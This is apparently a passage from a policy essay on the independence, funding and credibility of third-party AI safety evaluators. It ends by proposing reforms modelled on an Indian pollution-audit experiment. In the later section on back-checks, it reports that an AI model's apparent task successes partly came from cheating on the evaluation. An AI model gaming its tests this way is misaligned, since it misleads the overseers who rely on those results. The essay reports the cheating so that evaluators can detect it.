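The *AI Safety Index* found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached agreed danger levels. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do, as Anthropic did in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The Index's reviewers said this "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

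For the Index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a company survey. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. These grades deserve less weight than the finding about pauses. Each expert decided how much each indicator counted, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the panel agreed. Companies also get credit on one indicator for endorsing a public statement about superintelligence, which is more a political position than a safety practice.

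The four companies that didn't answer the survey (Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) took the last four places. They may be the least careful, or they may have lost marks partly because their practices weren't visible. Mistral told AFP that the framework doesn't suit a developer of open models (*Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns*). The finding about weakened pledges doesn't depend on the survey or the framework, because readers can compare the old and new texts themselves.

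By the summer, Anthropic and OpenAI had said they supported the option of a pause, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support one. The Index found that these offers applied only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped together on verifiable terms. None of the proposals defined what would start or end a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic have since paused or delayed some training on their own, for two and six weeks respectively, so they can evidently bear a short delay, but a pause long enough to lose the lead would be harder to accept.

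In *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, METR founder Beth Barnes argued that if a developer ever releases a catastrophically dangerous model, it will probably be because the developer believed the model was safe or expected someone else to do something dangerous anyway. Her remedy is good tests, which could correct a mistaken belief that a model is safe. If the tests were also concrete enough for developers to agree on how to respond to each result, no company would have to fear that it alone was holding back. Such an agreement is the best answer to the competitive incentive, but it works only if developers can check that their rivals are keeping it.

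### Shared funders and a small field

Donations can free an evaluator from relying on developers' money, but donors have interests and beliefs too. Leicht points out that many prominent evaluators share funders with the policy groups that want laws requiring evaluations. Those groups are in effect campaigning for work that would go to their sister organisations. His example is Dan Hendrycks, who helped draft California's SB 1047 while also involved with Gray Swan, a company that sells evaluations. Hendrycks resolved the conflict, but Leicht thinks it had already reduced support for the bill.

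*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces similar links around the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve member organisations. Some wealthy donors invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how much people would trust a climate monitor with the same ties to BP and Shell. His map isn't exhaustive, and a link doesn't show that anyone changed a finding, but it might give a sceptical official reason to doubt one.

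Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* looks for gaps in AEF-1. The standard's checklist covers whether evaluators work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, but not jobs they recently left or hope to get. In METR's November assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator had been discussing a job with Anthropic, yet METR could correctly answer "no" on the checklist. Bak-Coleman's source is METR's disclosure page, so METR disclosed more than the checklist required. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

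An evaluator may also have a conflict of interest if one of the developer's competitors owns a stake in it. Anthropic invested in the research company Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now one of the evaluators working inside OpenAI. The public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake only if Anthropic still holds it. American heart associations have a stricter rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines. A panel member with ties to the maker of a competing drug may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

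Evaluators with no ties to developers are hard to find because the field consists of a few dozen organisations. An article in Fortune (2026) argued for independent verification but acknowledged that most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies. Robin Bloomfield, founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that capable evaluators will probably have encountered the people they assess. Excluding everyone who worked for a developer in the past four years could leave too few people to do the tests. Evaluators could disclose those jobs with little effort, and anyone negotiating for a job at the company being assessed can reasonably step aside until the talks end.

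METR's conflict policy has a useful test for borderline cases, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust the assessment materially less. METR has disclosed that it shares an office building with some AI company staff and that some of its evaluators have close personal relationships with such people. A donor who fears AI may reward alarming findings, while friends and future employers may prefer reassuring ones, and nobody can assume that these pressures cancel out.

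### Officials' political interests

Politicians may dismiss a sound finding because acting on it would hurt an industry they depend on. President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", and CNBC describes him as unwilling to impede an industry that is driving the economy and the stock market. Presidents get credit for growth immediately, while the harm from an ignored warning may come after they leave office.

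Officials may also be too eager to use a finding if it concerns a foreign rival or a company they dislike. An American official could quote the SemiAnalysis figure as proof that Chinese developers are reckless, even though nobody has made the same count for American companies. In the United States, the recall of Fable 5 raised suspicions of favouritism because it followed Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

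Motives are hard for outsiders to prove, and the government may have known something it couldn't publish. Still, when officials treat similar evidence very differently, it is reasonable to ask why. Evaluators can make such differences easier to see by running the same test on models from several companies and countries and publishing the results together. An official who wants to act against only one company or country would then have to explain why.

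### Repeated releases after worrying results

All these pressures can lead evaluators to publish alarming results about a model that the developer releases anyway. Leicht fears that officials will learn to ignore such warnings. He argues that if the results reveal serious danger now, evaluators should openly oppose the release. If the results only show where the technology is heading, as he believes, the dramatic presentation is misleading. In both cases, evaluators lose credibility when the model is released and nothing terrible happens.

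He expects sceptics to say that evaluators worried about o1, but OpenAI released it and it did no substantial harm. He calls this a false equivalence, and a simple calculation shows how far he is right. Suppose every worrying release carries the same chance of serious harm, and an official thinks that chance is equally likely to be 5% or 1%. Ten releases would pass without harm about 60% of the time at the higher risk (0.95¹⁰) and 90% of the time at the lower one (0.99¹⁰). After ten releases without harm, the official should still think there is about a 40% chance that the higher figure is correct, down from 50%.

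But after a hundred releases without incident, the chance that the higher figure is correct would be under 2%, and evaluators couldn't fairly keep giving the same warning. They could protect their credibility by attaching a rough probability and time period to each warning, so that others could check how often they were right. A statement that a model "could be dangerous" can't be wrong, so officials learn nothing from it when the model turns out to be harmless.

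Nobody has measured whether officials and developers become less responsive. They reacted strongly to OpenAI's internal tests of GPT-6.1 Astra and to the warning about Fable 5 from Amazon's chief executive, but neither case shows that ordinary outside reports still influence them as much as before. Researchers could test this better with the Belfer Center's 179 serious findings, by comparing findings of similar severity from different years and giving developers the same number of months to respond to each.

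### Who has to prove what

A more basic criticism is that evaluations put the burden of proof on the wrong people. An adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, makes this case in *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping AI Corporations*. Leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, but they disagree about how likely this is and how to prevent it, so the adviser argues that developers should have to prove their work is safe before they continue. Evaluators instead assume that developers may continue until somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous. The UK's AISI says it doesn't aim to designate any system as "safe", so a model can pass every test without anyone having shown that it is safe.

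When an evaluation is inconclusive, the burden of proof determines whether the developer must add stronger safeguards. In the hypothetical example with a 20% threshold, the model succeeded in 18 of 100 trials, so its true success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 27%. The developer may release the model without stronger safeguards if the evaluator has to prove that the rate is above 20%, but must add them if the developer has to prove that the rate is below 20%. Any count from 13 to 27 successes in 100 trials would be inconclusive in the same way. Such results will be common because evaluators get little time and access.

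One commenter on the post argued that the law already lets companies do whatever it doesn't forbid, so the public has to make the case for regulation whether or not evaluators exist. The commenter cited American drug law, which by 1962 required manufacturers to prove a drug safe and effective before selling it, but only after a disaster and earlier, weaker rules. Other commenters said that legislators can't require a test nobody knows how to run, so today's evaluators are preparing the methods a strict law would need.

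The adviser also claims that evaluations make sense only alongside laws that don't exist, and that evaluations draw effort away from passing those laws. The first claim is partly out of date, since Illinois will require audits from 2028 and the EU's Code normally calls for outside evaluation, but neither makes a release depend on passing a test. The second claim has little evidence behind it, because nobody knows whether the donors who fund evaluations would otherwise have funded campaigns for those laws.

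Evaluators have claimed less for their work than this criticism suggests. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum says embedded evaluation complements wider oversight but can't replace it. The forum's chair, Conrad Stosz, told NPR that it is hard to say at any given time whether evaluations are sufficient, though he considers them among the best evidence available. Some evaluators already put part of the burden of proof on developers. When METR reviews a company's risk report, the company has to make the argument, and METR can conclude that the evidence doesn't support it, as it did with Anthropic.

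But Anthropic could carry on after that verdict. The criticism is therefore right about the rules that surround evaluations but wrong to blame the tests. A law could use the same tests and require a developer to stop when its evidence falls short. Some harmless models would then wait for months while their developers collect more evidence. This delay is easier to accept when a model might help kill thousands of people than when it might write something rude.

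### The audit experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence that better incentives can make auditors more honest comes from pollution control in India. Industrial plants in Gujarat chose and paid the private auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment that changed this arrangement for some plants but not others.

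In the reformed group, plants were assigned auditors at random instead of choosing them. Auditors were paid from a central pool, so they didn't depend on the plants for their fees. Other inspectors repeated some of the auditors' measurements as back-checks, and auditors had a financial incentive to report accurately.

Duflo and colleagues found that under the old arrangement, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. The reforms made the reports more truthful and greatly reduced the share of plants that auditors falsely reported as meeting the standard. Plants in the reformed group then cut their pollution. This result is the most relevant to AI evaluators because it shows that honest reports can change what the audited company does.

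The experiment combined several reforms, so it can't show clearly how much each contributed. The plants also faced a legal pollution limit and could get into trouble if an honest report showed they had exceeded it. Honest reports might have had much less effect if the plants had been free to ignore them.

### Which reforms could work for AI

| Reform in Gujarat | Possible version for AI | Main obstacle |
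|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A public body draws the evaluator from a list of qualified ones | Some fields have very few qualified evaluators |
| Payment from a central pool | Frontier developers pay a levy, and the public body pays evaluators a fixed fee | Legislators would have to set the levy |
| Back-checks | A second team repeats a sample of the tests on a saved version of the model | Time before release, and tests that are hard to repeat |
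| Accuracy incentives | Evaluators earn more if the second team confirms their results | No agreed way to establish the true answer |

Central payment could start soonest, because it doesn't require agreement on how to measure danger. It would also meet the AI Evaluator Forum's demand for funding that continues after unflattering findings. A levy of 0.1% on a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would raise $20 million, twice the yearly budget of the US government's testing centre. Evaluators would depend less on both developers and donors. The body that distributed the money would need protection from politicians, or evaluators would become dependent on them instead.

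Random assignment can work even with two or three candidates, since the developer couldn't pick the most lenient one. But an evaluator that knows a company's systems often finds more, as the British and American institutes did over a year of attacks on Anthropic's safeguards. The public body could therefore assign an evaluator for two years at a time and then draw again. Before each draw, it would have to exclude anyone with a serious conflict of interest, which might sometimes leave only one candidate in a field this small.

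Back-checks are harder for AI evaluations than they were in Gujarat, where an inspector could measure the same plant's emissions again. In fathomai's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown, who runs the auditing firm BABL AI, explains that an AI agent can meet so many different situations that a repeatable test is very difficult, and an outside auditor may have to test small components separately. A second team could begin with simpler checks: confirming which version the first team tested, rescoring a random sample of the transcripts, and looking for successes that came from cheating. When METR's human reviewers did this last check on GPT-5.4, they cut the estimated length of the tasks it could complete by about half.

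AI evaluators should not be paid for accuracy yet, because they are often looking for a danger that nobody has described, whereas the auditors in Gujarat measured a known quantity. If evaluators' pay depended on a second team agreeing with them, they would earn the most by running standard tests and ignoring anything strange. It would be safer to pay a fixed fee and use back-checks only to remove evaluators who are repeatedly careless or dishonest.

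The scheme would fail if developers could turn away their assigned evaluators, so it would need to give evaluators a legal right of access and require developers to respond to the findings. Developers could try part of it voluntarily first. There are too few developers for an experiment on the scale of Gujarat's, but researchers could randomise individual tests. For each new model, a public body would choose the evaluators for half of the tests at random, and the developer would choose the rest. A second team would then repeat a sample of tests from both halves without knowing who had chosen the original evaluators. If the evaluators chosen by the developer missed more problems, the case for letting developers choose would be much weaker.
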